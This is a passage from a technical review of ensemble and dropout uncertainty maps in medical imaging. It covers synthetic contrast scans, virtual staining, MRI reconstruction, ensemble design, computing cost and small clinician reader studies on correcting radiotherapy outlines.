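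The reference outlines were weaker here because no expert had drawn the lumen. Instead, a network trained on the Oxford scans outlined it on the real contrast CTs, and people reviewed the results. That network and the synthesis model could share some biases learned from the Oxford data, though the lumen is much easier to outline on real contrast CT.

Eighteen of the 61 patients had a stent, a tube placed inside the vessel. None of the training scans contained one. The ensemble's AUROC for distinguishing slices with a stent from those without was between 0.78 and 0.81, depending on how the map was reduced to one number. Excluding BayesDiff, the methods ranged from 0.75 to 0.85. A detector based on distance from the training images in the network's internal representation scored below 0.45, which is worse than guessing.

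In the two examples shown, uncertainty was concentrated where the synthetic anatomy was wrong, and the highest values were not always on the stent. This is more useful for finding errors than a map that only marks the stent, because a model might still draw the lumen correctly around a stent.

These results cover only one vessel and one synthesis model. Ou and colleagues expect their approach to work on other organs, but have not tested this. The aorta is also easier than a tumour in one respect, because every patient has an aorta. The test measures whether the model drew the channel in the right shape and place, so an invented lesion in the liver would not have counted as an error.

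### A false tumour in contrast MRI

An earlier study, *Uncertainty Estimation in Contrast-Enhanced MR Image Translation with Multi-Axis Fusion* (2023), produced this kind of invention. In brain MRI, contrast agent accumulates where a tumour has made the blood vessels leaky. Baltruschat, Janbakhshi and colleagues computed the contrast scan from three scans taken without contrast. They trained on 1,125 brain-tumour examinations and held out 126.

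They compared a deep ensemble of nine networks with nine dropout predictions from one network. Their own method, multi-axis fusion, sliced the scan in nine directions, ran the same network on each set of slices, and used the variance of the nine results as the uncertainty. For each examination, they correlated average uncertainty with average intensity error, separately for the tumour and for healthy brain.

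| Correlation | Deep ensemble | Monte Carlo dropout | Nine slicing directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson, tumour | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Pearson, healthy tissue | 0.38 | -0.11 | 0.89 |
| Kendall rank correlation, tumour | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Kendall rank correlation, healthy tissue | 0.31 | -0.16 | 0.63 |

The ensemble's uncertainty correlated moderately with error. Multi-axis fusion was clearly better in healthy tissue, but its advantage in the tumour disappeared when the researchers compared ranks. A Kendall correlation of 0.43 means that in about 71% of patient pairs, the patient with higher uncertainty also had higher error.

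These figures concern intensity, so they don't show whether the maps revealed wrong anatomy. The only evidence on that is one example, which the researchers chose because all three methods had drawn a bright tumour in the right temporal lobe where the real contrast scan showed none. The false tumour was fainter in the ensemble's image but still visible in its error map, and the ensemble's uncertainty map did not highlight it. The dropout uncertainty map highlighted it slightly, along with correct structures, and the multi-axis fusion map highlighted it strongly.

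Slicing in a different direction may have helped because it changes the context the network receives around each voxel. A patch that resembles a tumour in a horizontal slice can look like ordinary tissue in a vertical one. The nine ensemble members all received the same slices, so they could all mistake the patch for a tumour. One example can't show how often this happens.

A dark map can do harm if a reader takes it as reassurance. In *Dense Temporal Contrast Synthesis via Conditioned Latent Transport* (2026), four radiologists viewed synthetic contrast MRI, and an uncertainty map made from ten runs with different noise increased their confidence in 32% of cases. A map like the ensemble's might make a radiologist more confident in a false tumour.

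Dropout was the weakest method for contrast MRI and the strongest for the aorta. Baltruschat and colleagues switched off 10% of the units and Ou and colleagues switched off 50%, but the studies differ in too many other ways to show whether this explains the result. *Towards Reliable AI-Based Histological Staining* (2026) uses ensembles of ten networks instead of dropout, citing a study that found dropout poorly calibrated for networks trained on unmatched images.

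Contrast synthesis still does not reliably place lesions. *Toward Contrast-Free Breast MRI* (2026) cites reports of poor overlap between the bright areas in synthetic breast scans and the actual lesions.

### Ensembles that invent the same tissue

Virtual staining gives broader evidence about realistic mistakes than a single false tumour does. Pathologists stain tissue to make its structures visible under a microscope, and a network can compute the stained image from an unstained or differently stained one. *Hallucination Detection in Virtually-Stained Histology* (Oh, Falahkheirkhah and colleagues, 2024) tested error detection on seven such tasks, with two kinds of network for each task. Some of the outputs looked realistic but had lost cell nuclei or replaced one tissue feature with another.

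They rejected the most doubtful image patches first and measured how much more closely the remaining patches matched the real stain. On their scale, a random order scores 0% and a perfect order 100%. Ensembles of ten scored 42% on average, and ensembles of four 13%. Their own detector, which scored 52%, measures how far a patch's internal representation lies from those of patches that the network had rendered accurately.

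On the one task where Oh and colleagues measured errors in tissue structure, the advantage disappeared. The ensemble of ten scored 35% and their detector 33%. They suggest that ensemble members may "hallucinate alike" because of shared biases.

### Lesions that the input does show

*Using Uncertainty in Deep Learning Reconstruction for Cone-Beam CT of the Brain* (Wu, Sisniega and colleagues, 2021) found that uncertainty maps highlighted unfamiliar lesions. The network turned noisy cone-beam CTs into cleaner images. Its training data came from people with healthy brains or enlarged fluid spaces, and included no haemorrhages or strokes. The researchers tested it on a healthy brain with simulated lesions of various sizes, shapes and contrasts, and on scans with real lesions. They measured uncertainty with 16 dropout predictions from one network, not with an ensemble.

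In one example, a simulated haemorrhage was 38 HU brighter than the surrounding brain, but only 18 HU brighter in the network's image. Uncertainty was highest at the lesion. Across simulated lesions with different positions, sizes and contrasts, those with larger errors tended to have higher uncertainty. Wu and colleagues show this in plots but don't give a correlation coefficient.

They then used the map to correct the image automatically. Each voxel of the final image is a weighted average of the network's output and a conventional reconstruction from the measured X-rays. The network's weight is

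$$\beta=\left(\frac{\sigma_m-\sigma}{\sigma_m}\right)^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the uncertainty (slightly widened around each uncertain area) and $\sigma_m$ is the level above which the network's output is ignored. At half that level, the network contributes 25% and the conventional reconstruction 75%. This raised the contrast of the simulated haemorrhage from 18 to 32 HU. A more elaborate version, which fitted the image to the X-ray measurements, reached 33 HU.

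On its own, the network rendered dark lesions less accurately than bright ones. Wu and colleagues think this may be because dark lesions resemble the shading from scattered X-rays, which the network has learned to remove. The version fitted to the X-ray measurements narrowed the spread of the contrast errors (the interquartile range) by 58% for dark lesions and 51% for bright ones.

### Spread in intensity and errors in volume

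In accelerated MRI, the scanner saves time by collecting only part of the usual data, and a network fills in the rest. Many different images can fit the same partial data. In *How Should We Evaluate Uncertainty in Accelerated MRI Reconstruction?* (2025), Trautmann, Wijeratne and colleagues asked whether the spread in voxel intensity shows how much the reconstructed anatomy can be trusted.

The researchers trained ensembles of five to ten members for each of five kinds of network, and reconstructed 20 brain scans of people presumed healthy. A segmentation program measured the volumes of brain structures in every reconstruction and in the image made from the full data. All the ensembles had consistent errors in volume. The two kinds of network with the best image-quality scores had larger consistent errors than the weaker ones, even though their volumes varied less. The researchers also measured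 how much the reconstructions stretched or shrank parts of the brain. The map of voxel standard deviation did not show this distortion.

The revised version of *Evaluating structural uncertainty in accelerated MRI* (2025) also reports that the spread in intensity was a poor guide to how much the members differed in volume. Geometry helps explain this. If one member reconstructs a round structure with a radius of 10.1 mm instead of 10 mm, the volume grows by 3%, but with 1 mm voxels the intensities at the edge change by only about a tenth of the contrast with the surrounding tissue. Random noise in every voxel could produce a brighter map of the spread while leaving the volume almost unchanged, because the errors mostly cancel.

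A researcher who needs volumes can measure them on each ensemble member's reconstruction and check the spread, but this would not reveal errors that the members share. The segmentation program also introduces errors, and its faster setting added more bias.

The brains in this study had no known disease, so it provides no evidence about missed lesions. In *Mind the Detail*, Morshuis, Schlarmann and colleagues studied missed lesions in accelerated knee MRI. They compared sets of three reconstructions from either repeated runs of a diffusion model or three networks trained from different random starts. Small or rare abnormalities could be missing from all three. To find more of them, they altered reconstructions so that suspicious areas differed as much as possible while still fitting the measured data. A separate detection network then found more real abnormalities, with no loss of average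 precision. No radiologists took part, so it is unclear whether a person would benefit as much.

Uncertainty can be high even over lesions that a reconstruction shows. *Mind the Detail* cites an ensemble study that found this, and *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (2026) reports it for a network that predicts a range of values at each pixel. The 2026 paper proposes using uncertainty maps to find abnormal tissue. A bright area on such a map may therefore mark a lesion that the network has drawn correctly, which helps draw attention to disease but counts as a false alarm in a test of error detection.

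### Whether the measurements contain the answer

The maps seem to work best when the input contains something unlike the training data that strongly affects the network's output. The lesions were present in the cone-beam scans and the stents in the non-contrast CTs, and random changes to the network produced different outputs at or near them. For contrast-enhanced MRI, an input patch that looks like a tumour may closely resemble the training images. The input doesn't show whether the contrast agent would accumulate there, and networks trained on the same images can all make the same prediction.

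This explanation fits the studies but remains untested, because none compared the two situations using the same uncertainty method. A lesion that is visible in the input may also not be preserved in the output, since Cohen and colleagues' networks learned during training to erase plainly visible tumours.

When an image is reconstructed from raw measurements, software can check it against those measurements without relying on disagreement. *Principled Confidence Estimation for Deep Computed Tomography* (2026) generates several CT images with a diffusion model and rejects those that don't fit the X-ray data closely enough. The images that passed were much closer to the true image. This check can catch an invented lesion that contradicts the data, even if every image contains it, but it can't settle cases like those in the knee study, where images with and without an abnormality fitted the same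 measurements. The check isn't available for synthetic contrast scans, because no one has measured where the contrast agent would have gone.

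## Does it matter how the ensemble is built?

Ensemble members disagree because researchers trained or ran them differently. Sometimes only the random starting weights differ. In other ensembles, the training scans, the architecture or the stage of training differ too. These choices affect both the uncertainty map and the computation needed to produce it.

### Where the differences come from

The members of a deep ensemble train on the same scans and differ only in their random seed, so they disagree where the training data allow several solutions.

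A cross-validation ensemble is often a by-product of testing. By default, the nnU-Net software divides the training scans into five parts and trains five networks, leaving out a different part each time so that it can test each network on scans the network wasn't trained on. To segment new patients' scans, it averages the five networks' predictions. Any two of these networks share three quarters of their training scans.

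Their disagreement has two sources. If $p$ is a member's prediction at a voxel and $S$ is the set of scans it trained on, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(p)=\mathbb{E}_S[\mathrm{Var}(p\mid S)]+\mathrm{Var}_S(\mathbb{E}[p\mid S]).$$

The first term is the variation between seeds when the training scans stay the same, and the second is the effect of changing the scans. Disagreement in a deep ensemble includes only the first term.

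Suppose one training patient has a horseshoe kidney, where the two kidneys are joined. Four of the five cross-validation networks train on that scan. For a new patient with the same anatomy, these four might give the joining tissue a kidney probability of 0.9 and the fifth might give it 0.2, a variance of 0.08. In a deep ensemble, all five members would train on the scan and might all give 0.9. The extra disagreement is a false alarm if the output is right, but it also shows that the output depends on a single training scan.

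A checkpoint ensemble uses copies of one network saved at different stages of training. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation for nnU-Net*, divided one training run into three cycles. Each cycle began with large weight changes, to push the network towards a different solution. Near the end of each cycle, they stopped shrinking the changes, so the weights kept moving around that solution, and saved ten copies. The 30 copies vary around each solution as well as between the three solutions. *Rel-UNet* (2025) uses only three checkpoints from one run to map uncertainty in kidney tumours. Rathore and colleagues mix layers from three copies of a network, which can give $3^L$ members from $L$ layers, or 59,049 from ten, but all of these members reuse the same three sets of weights.

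Monte Carlo dropout also needs only one trained network. Its disagreement measures how much the output changes when random units are dropped, so the predictions usually stay close to a single solution. At the other extreme, a mixed ensemble combines different architectures or even different programs, which can expose errors that come from one design.

### Deep and cross-validation ensembles compared

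Kirscher and colleagues compared cross-validation ensembles with deep ensembles in May 2026. They trained five nnU-Nets for each, with the same architecture and training settings, on three collections in which several experts had outlined every image. The table lists the cross-validation ensemble's result first and the deep ensemble's second, with an asterisk marking statistically significant differences.

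| Measure | Pelvic MRI (19 patients, 5 experts) | Abdominal CT (89 scans, 3 experts) | Retinal photographs (749 images, 6 experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice score | 0.846, 0.852 | 0.935, 0.936 | 0.931, 0.932* |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.193, 0.167* | 0.196, 0.183* | 0.199, 0.179* |
| Correlation of the entropy map with expert disagreement | 0.544, 0.545 | 0.503, 0.492* | 0.737, 0.729* |
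| Distance between the members' and the experts' outlines (lower is better) | 0.162, 0.168 | 0.088, 0.092 | 0.082, 0.086* |

The deep ensemble and the cross-validation ensemble segmented about equally well. The deep ensemble's calibration error was 7 to 13% lower across the three collections. The cross-validation ensemble matched expert disagreement slightly better on the CT scans and the retinal photographs. Kirscher and colleagues suggest that varying the training data partly mimics the variation between experts.

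For failure detection, they ranked images by the average pairwise Dice between members and calculated the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better. The last two columns show how far this area falls below the average Dice error, which is the area a random ranking would give.

| Collection | Area, cross-validation (95% interval) | Area, deep ensemble (95% interval) | Gain over random ranking, cross-validation | Same, deep ensemble |
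|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pelvic MRI | 0.097 (0.089–0.138) | 0.093 (0.087–0.139) | 0.057 | 0.055 |
| Abdominal CT | 0.046 (0.039–0.054) | 0.044 (0.038–0.052) | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| Retinal photographs | 0.057 (0.052–0.062) | 0.055 (0.051–0.059) | 0.012 | 0.013 |

The deep ensemble has the smaller area each time, but only by 0.002 to 0.004. The intervals overlap almost completely, and none of the differences is significant. The gains over a random ranking are nearly identical, so most of the small advantage seems to come from slightly better outlines. Kirscher and colleagues recommend deep ensembles for failure detection, but their results give little reason to prefer them.

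On scans from unfamiliar sources, the result varied by collection. The deep ensemble's area was 0.026 lower on the pelvic MRI (interval from 0.081 lower to 0.007 higher), which had only four test patients, and 0.043 higher on the retinal photographs (interval from 0.003 lower to 0.117 higher).

Some of the improvement in calibration could come from extra training data, because each member of the deep ensemble trained on all the available scans, while each member of the other ensemble trained on 80% of them.

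### Studies that used the wrong name

Kirscher and colleagues also audited 14 segmentation studies from 2020 to 2025. Ten reported using a deep ensemble, but seven of those had used a cross-validation ensemble. Three others correctly reported using cross-validation ensembles, and the remaining study varied the penalty for errors during training. The 14 studies came from a literature search and manual screening, so the proportion that mislabelled their ensembles may not apply to the whole field.

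*Reliability of uncertainty quantification methods for deep learning auto-segmentation* (van Aalst, Maruccio and colleagues, 2025), one of the seven studies, made the mistake as recently as late 2025. Another of the seven is the 2020 brain-tumour study by Jungo, Balsiger and Reyes, which used ten-fold cross-validation. It appears to be the study that Mehta and colleagues cited as evidence that deep ensembles are more reliable than the alternatives.

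An older result that favours "deep ensembles" may therefore be evidence for cross-validation ensembles. If the result is about which scans failed, it probably holds for both kinds, since they ranked failures about equally well. Calibration figures and comparisons with expert disagreement are less likely to carry over. It is riskier still to use a cross-validation ensemble to judge whether more training data would remove the disagreement, because some of the disagreement arises only from each member missing a fifth of the data.

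The type of ensemble also determines which scans can test it fairly. In a cross-validation ensemble, most members have trained on any given training scan, whereas the members of a deep ensemble can all hold out the same scans. For this reason, Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, studied disagreement using networks with different seeds, although they also had a cross-validation ensemble.

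### Mixing architectures

*Segmenting with confidence through uncertainty quantification for brain tumor imaging* (Guennoun, Nedelec and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test of mixed architectures. It used 1,655 MRI scans to train networks to outline meningiomas, tumours of the membranes around the brain, and compared five networks of the same architecture with five networks of three architectures. Within each ensemble, the networks also differed in their training scans and training penalty settings, so neither was a deep ensemble in the strict sense.

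Each network gave a range of plausible tumour probabilities at every voxel instead of a single value. To get a 95% interval for the tumour's volume, the researchers drew 1,000 probabilities per voxel, each from a randomly chosen network. The lower bound counted voxels where at least 97.5% of the draws indicated tumour, and the upper bound counted those where at least 2.5% did. If one network firmly disagrees with the others, it supplies about 20% of the draws, which is enough to exclude a voxel from the lower bound or include it in the upper one.

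They tested the intervals on 68 scans from their own hospital and on 353 patients from another. Coverage is the share of tumours whose true volume fell inside the interval. The last two columns give $R^2$, the share of the variation in error explained by the interval's width, at their own hospital.

| Method | Coverage, own hospital | Coverage, other hospital | Segmentation error explained | Volume error explained |
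|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five networks, one architecture | 87% | 61% | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Five networks, three architectures | 93% | 73% | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Dropout, 20% of units off | 66% | 18–21% | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Dropout, 50% of units off | 72% | 18–21% | 0.65 | 0.55 |

Mixing architectures improved coverage. At the first hospital, the improvement amounted to about four scans, but the larger test at the second hospital showed a bigger one. Even there, an interval meant to contain 95% of the true volumes contained only 73%. (The second hospital's scans had the skull removed, which may have contributed to the drop.)

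Dropout's intervals were much too narrow, yet their width tracked the errors about as well as the ensembles' did. To choose which scans to review, a clinic only needs to rank them by interval width, but it needs good coverage if it reports the interval as a range for the tumour's volume. The mixed ensemble was better for reporting a range, but its interval width had the weakest relation to volume error.

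*Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* combined separate programs, some based on neural networks and others on matching the scan to labelled brains. Three programs outlined the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory, as accurately as five did. The study counted an outline as a failure if its Dice score was below 0.82. The entropy of the three programs' average caught 92% of failures, and 44% of the outlines it flagged were failures. Variance and mutual information caught 83% of failures, and about 35% of the outlines they flagged were failures. The study didn't compare these warnings with those from five programs or from several copies of one program, so it can't show whether combining different programs improved the warnings.

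### How many members are enough?

A variance calculated from a few members is imprecise. If the predictions at a voxel follow a normal distribution, its relative standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{M-1}},$$

which is 71% for five members, 47% for ten and 20% for fifty. Two voxels with the same underlying disagreement can therefore look quite different on a five-member map.

Averaging over many voxels removes some of this noise. In the throat-cancer study by Sahlsten and colleagues, an ensemble that also used dropout produced 300 predictions per voxel, and its maps were smoother than those of a five-member deep ensemble. But *Application of simultaneous uncertainty quantification for image segmentation with probabilistic deep learning*, a closely related paper, reports that the two methods were about equally useful for predicting outline quality and choosing cases to refer to an expert.

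The benefit of extra dropout predictions also levels off. *CheXmask-U* (2025) measured the correlation between uncertainty and errors in the position of anatomical landmarks on chest X-rays. It rose from 0.52 with 10 predictions to 0.59 with 50, and was still 0.59 with 200. The running time for the whole test set grew from 32 seconds to 142 and then 557.

There is less evidence about separately trained networks. *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) found that four models estimated epistemic uncertainty about as well as ten, but it tested them on multiple-choice questions, not images. In virtual staining, however, ensembles of ten detected errors much better than ensembles of four.

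Adding members to an ensemble can't remove the errors that its members share. Choi and colleagues' five-member cross-validation ensemble had an effective size of 1.26. At the same correlation between failures, ten members would have an effective size of 1.31, and it could not exceed 1.35 however many members were added.

### Cheaper methods as error flags

Several studies support the reputation of ensembles. Zenk and colleagues trained five networks on the same data with different seeds and found that this ensemble was the best overall at ranking failed scans, with dropout close behind. Musah, Kalaiwo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Breast Tumor Segmentation in Ultrasound*, measured a calibration error of 3.0% for an ensemble and 3.7% for dropout. (They call it a deep ensemble, but say that its variation comes partly from data splits.) Mutual information was more than six times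 as high for the ensemble as for dropout. Their table treats lower values as better, which is doubtful, because the networks scored a Dice of only 0.49 on these unfamiliar images, so high uncertainty was appropriate.

Maganti and Gowda tested error detection directly on four collections of 2D images. The table gives the AUROC with variance as the uncertainty measure.

| Images (number used for training) | Dropout, 6 predictions | Dropout, 50 predictions | 6 altered copies of the image | 5 separately trained networks |
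|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal vessels, DRIVE (16) | 0.839 | 0.857 | 0.858 | 0.806 |
| Retinal vessels, FIVES (520) | 0.852 | 0.878 | 0.858 | 0.881 |
| Skin lesions (1,686) | 0.803 | 0.840 | 0.867 | 0.896 |
| Polyps (650) | 0.832 | 0.866 | 0.897 | 0.908 |

The ensemble had the highest score on three collections, but its lead over altered copies was not significant for polyps. On FIVES, it barely beat 50 dropout predictions. On DRIVE, it was clearly the worst, possibly because networks trained on only 16 images learned the same mistakes, though Maganti and Gowda didn't test this explanation. The ranking also depends on the unit of review. On DRIVE, switching from single pixels to larger regions changed the best method in 63% of the settings they tried.

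A single network's entropy takes very little extra computation and can detect errors about as well as an ensemble. In Jungo and Reyes' study of brain tumours, it located errors as well as an ensemble of ten networks did. Shet and colleagues compared an ensemble of three networks, trained from different random seeds, with a single network on 271 brain-tumour scans, using each one's confidence to detect its errors. The ensemble's AUROC was higher by 0.004 to 0.009, depending on the part of the tumour.

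Shet and colleagues saw a larger difference when they degraded the scans. Under severe uneven brightness, the single network's average uncertainty rose by about 5% and the ensemble's disagreement by 23%. They conclude that disagreement is a more sensitive sign of a degraded scan. The percentages alone don't show this, because a measure that varies widely between normal scans could rise by 23% and still fail to identify the degraded ones. Disagreement also became slightly worse at locating the wrong voxels as the degradation increased.

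Checkpoint ensembles have done better than deep ensembles on calibration. On heart MRI from two scanner makers, Zhao and colleagues measured calibration errors of 2.8% and 2.6% for their 30 checkpoints, 3.2% and 2.9% for a five-member deep ensemble, and 3.4% and 3.0% for dropout. However, the checkpoint ensemble had six times as many members as the deep ensemble. The evidence that checkpoints also locate errors better is limited to a few example images, including one where the deep ensemble missed part of a badly outlined right ventricle. For synthetic contrast CT, dropout clearly beat an ensemble.

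Ensembles are therefore a good first choice for segmentation, but their advantage as error flags is often small and sometimes absent.

### Training once, running every day

Shet and colleagues needed about 29 hours on a high-end graphics processor to train one network for 1,000 epochs (rounds of training), and stopped at three seeds because of the computing time. The table applies their 29-hour figure to the other methods. Its number of runs per scan is typical of the studies above.

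| Method | Training time | Network runs per scan |
|---|---|---|
| Single network with entropy | 29 hours | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 29 hours | 10–50 |
| Altered copies of the scan | 29 hours | 6 |
| Checkpoint ensemble, 1,200 epochs | 35 hours | 30 |
| Cross-validation ensemble of five | 145 hours, often already spent | 5 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 145 hours, often in addition to cross-validation | 5 |

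Methods that take less time to train can need more computation to run. A checkpoint ensemble takes 110 fewer hours to train than a deep ensemble, but Zhao and colleagues' version needs six times as many network runs per patient. Musah and colleagues report that dropout and ensembles made their predictions 10 to 25 times slower, which matters for ultrasound because doctors view it live.

The choice of ensemble members can matter more than their number. In the hippocampus study, running all five programs emitted an estimated 155 g of carbon dioxide per patient. Running only the best three, which excluded the two slowest, emitted an estimated 28 g.

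## Do uncertainty maps help clinicians find and correct errors?

An ensemble's extra computation is worthwhile only if it leads to better decisions. For that, three separate things must be true: uncertainty is higher where the output is wrong, reviewers who see the map find more errors or work faster, and patients get better treatment as a result.

The first claim has by far the most evidence, nearly all of it from calculations that involved no reviewer. A few studies also include a clinician's judgement. In *Clinical assessment of deep learning-based uncertainty maps in lung cancer segmentation*, for example, Maruccio, Eppinga and colleagues found that average uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout correlated strongly with a radiation oncologist's opinion of the outlines. But a correlation doesn't make a map useful, and *Budget-Aware Uncertainty for Radiotherapy Segmentation QA Using nnU-Net*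 (2026) points out that many studies never test whether a map highlights true errors when the reviewer has time to check only part of the scan.

The evidence for the second claim comes from a handful of small reader studies with conflicting results. None of them tested the third claim.

### Prostate outlines corrected twice

*Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation* (Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed of these studies. The researchers, working at Skåne University Hospital in Lund, Sweden, used MRI scans from 434 patients to train two cross-validation ensembles of ten networks each, one for the prostate (the treatment target) and one for the rectum. They averaged the ten outputs to produce the outline and used their standard deviation at each voxel as the uncertainty map.

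The researchers saved the map in PET scan format so that the clinic's usual planning software could overlay it on the MRI in colours from blue to red. The colour scale was the same for every patient, and the oncologists could adjust the map's opacity.

Four oncologists with 7 to 18 years of outlining experience corrected the networks' outlines for 35 new patients without the uncertainty map. At least four weeks later, they started again from the same uncorrected outlines, this time with the map.

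Three of the four recorded their times. Their median time per patient fell by 0.7 minutes from 4.5, by 1 minute from 7, and by 2 minutes from 6, a saving of 14 to 33%. The fourth estimated 7 minutes per patient in both rounds.

All four oncologists changed fewer prostate voxels in the second round. The number of edited voxels fell by half where the standard deviation was below 0.1. The map seemed mainly to reduce editing in low-uncertainty areas, although Rogowski and colleagues had expected it to draw attention to uncertain ones. Edits to the rectum showed no clear trend.

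The oncologists' prostate outlines also varied less in volume, though not in Dice score, and agreement on the rectum outlines did not change. This is weak evidence that the oncologists agreed more with each other, because the researchers compared each corrected outline with the network's, and four oncologists who edit less will all end up closer to the network's outline whether or not it is correct.

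Three of the four oncologists found the map helpful. With the map, the group rated the rectum outlines slightly lower and was slightly less confident in its final prostate outlines, but the researchers thought these differences were too small to matter clinically. The oncologist who did not find the map helpful was the one whose ratings changed most.

The study did not compare the corrected outlines with an independent reference, so it doesn't show whether the corrections were improvements. There was also little to correct, with a median Dice score of 0.97 to 0.99 between the original and corrected outlines in the first round. For one patient, an oncologist changed the prostate outline substantially without the map (a Dice score of 0.91 with the original) but left it almost unchanged with the map (0.98). The map may have discouraged the edit, but the study doesn't show whether the edit was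 needed.

### Practice can look like a benefit

Every oncologist in the prostate study used the map in the second round, so the time saving could have come from practice. A study of rectal cancer outlines avoided this problem by varying the order. *Impact of uncertainty maps on manual editing of rectal cancer segmentation* (Maruccio, Simões and colleagues, 2026) reports its qualitative findings. A conference abstract published by ESTRO (2026), the European radiotherapy society, gives figures for what appears to be the same study.

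Six clinicians edited ten outlines in each of two phases, two months apart. In each phase, they had an uncertainty map for five of the outlines. The median editing time was 4.2 minutes with the map and 4.1 minutes without it, but it fell from 6.2 minutes in the first phase to 3.4 minutes in the second. This 45% reduction exceeds any saving in the prostate study. The tasks were different, but a practice effect of this size could explain the entire prostate result.

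The clinicians had little trust in the maps and used them mainly for confirmation. Workload, mood, memory and the tendency to stick with a first impression influenced their decisions more than the maps did. Maruccio and colleagues suggest that maps may have limited value when the outlines are already good. The study could also have missed a small time saving, because it had only six clinicians and editing times varied widely (a standard deviation of 3.3 minutes).

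The review *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026) nevertheless repeats the claim that uncertainty maps save time, in wording close to the prostate study's conclusion.

### More trust, whether or not the outline is right

A third study did find a time saving that is hard to explain as a practice effect. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, asked nine physicians to judge a network's outlines on MRI scans of 30 patients. Each physician saw 15 cases with an uncertainty map and 15 without.

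| | Without map | With map |
|---|---|---|
| Average review time | 45.2 seconds | 38.6 seconds |
| Trust in the outline (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Rated quality of the outline (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 3.7 |

Trust rose most among the least experienced physicians, but more trust is an improvement only when the outline is accurate. The researchers deliberately included ten cases with relatively poor outlines, for which a useful map should have lowered trust. They report averages over good and poor outlines together, so it is unclear whether trust fell for the poor ones.

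The map highlighted the wrong area in four of the five worst outlines. Duan and colleagues did not measure whether the physicians noticed these errors. The physicians only rated the outlines, so the study can't show whether they would have corrected the errors.

A much larger study included an uncertainty display but did not test its effect. In *Anatomy-Change-Aware Bidirectional Selective State-Space Memory* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), 17 oncologists in Bangladesh outlined organs and tumours on 305 chest CTs, with and without AI outlines. The AI outlines reduced outlining time by 75 to 80%. The oncologists turned on the uncertainty display in 88% of the AI-assisted cases, but the study did not compare AI outlines with and without the display.

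The results for junior oncologists suggest that such a display doesn't ensure useful corrections. The juniors accepted 31% of the AI outlines without editing, but their edits raised the average overlap with the reference (intersection over union) only from 0.923 to 0.925. On average, the edits must have introduced almost as much error as they removed. Experts accepted 66% unedited and still raised the overlap to 0.970.

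### Jumping to the worst slices

A reviewer with little time might do better to go straight to the slices most likely to contain a serious error. *Visual Analysis of Contour Ensembles in the Context of Radiotherapy* (Chaves-de-Plaza, 2025), a thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes a test of software that suggests which slices to review first. (Chaves-de-Plaza, Mody and colleagues also published the work as a journal article.) The software measured uncertainty as the standard deviation of ten predictions from a Bayesian neural network, each made with different weights.

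A radiation oncologist and a radiotherapy technologist from a Dutch proton centre looked for errors in outlines of head-and-neck organs, first in their usual way and then with software that let them rank slices by a weighted mix of uncertainty, planned dose and error. The oncologist gave 65% of the weight to dose and 25% to uncertainty, while the technologist weighted the two equally. They already used dose to set priorities, but both doubted that the uncertainty was reliable.

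Neither clinician liked the suggested order of slices. The oncologist said that "jumping between slices is not logical", and both found the order tiring to follow and had trouble keeping the three-dimensional anatomy in mind. The technologist repeatedly went back to scrolling through the slices in sequence, and the oncologist followed one list in reverse. For all three organs the thesis analyses, both clinicians needed more slice changes to cover the suggested slices than a random order would have required. The sample is tiny, and more practice or a clearer interface might have helped.

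Chaves-de-Plaza then simulated the review of six organs in 42 patients. The simulated reviewer took an average of 4.2 seconds to inspect a slice, plus time to correct any errors. In some runs, each inspection took 4 seconds longer, to represent the effort of jumping between slices.

| Slices reviewed | Number of slices | Share of error covered | Total time | Total time with 4 extra seconds per slice |
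|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, in sequence | 140 | 100% | 1,036 seconds | – |
| Only those with errors | 98 | 100% | 855 seconds | 1,233 seconds |
| Only those where the dose exceeds a limit | 96 | 68% | 659 seconds | 1,031 seconds |

Reviewing only the slices with errors took 17% less time, but this saving would disappear if jumping between slices added about two seconds per slice. The 17% is also a best case, because the simulation used the true errors to choose the slices. A real uncertainty map would flag some correct slices and miss some with errors.

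Choosing slices by dose saved more time but left almost a third of the error unseen, and 80% of it for the brainstem. Errors in low-dose slices may be harmless, but the simulation didn't include recalculating the treatment plans to check this.

How uncertainty is displayed may also affect whether clinicians use it. Huet-Dastarac, van Acht and colleagues, in *Quantifying and visualising uncertainty in deep learning-based segmentation for radiation therapy*, asked 16 clinicians at four institutions to rate ten ways of displaying it. The favourite coloured the outline green where uncertainty was low and red where it was high, and scored an average of 3.87 out of 5. A percentage for the whole organ scored 1.73. Several groups wanted to see a red or green flag for each organ first, with details only for the red ones.

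A red-and-green display is easier to read than a continuous map, but someone must choose the warning threshold in advance, and the reviewer can't see how close a green section is to that threshold. The ratings show which designs clinicians prefer, but Huet-Dastarac and colleagues did not test whether any design helped clinicians find errors.

### How warnings can mislead

Reviewers may stop checking areas that the map doesn't flag. The most direct evidence is the fall in edits to low-uncertainty parts of the prostate, although the study can't show whether those edits were needed. One comment from the oncologists was that inexperienced colleagues might hesitate to edit outside the coloured region. In *A Clinically-Compatible Workflow for Computer-Aided Assessment of Brain Disease Activity*, a multiple sclerosis study without uncertainty maps, one of three experts added only one lesion to those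 the software had marked, and also sped up the most. The researchers saw a risk of trusting the software too much, though this expert performed better overall with it.

Clinicians who skip confident areas can miss many errors. In the head-and-neck study by Lei and colleagues, all six networks agreed on slightly more than half of the mislabelled voxels. Rogowski and colleagues also warn that low uncertainty can create false confidence at a hospital whose outlining practice differs from the one in the training data.

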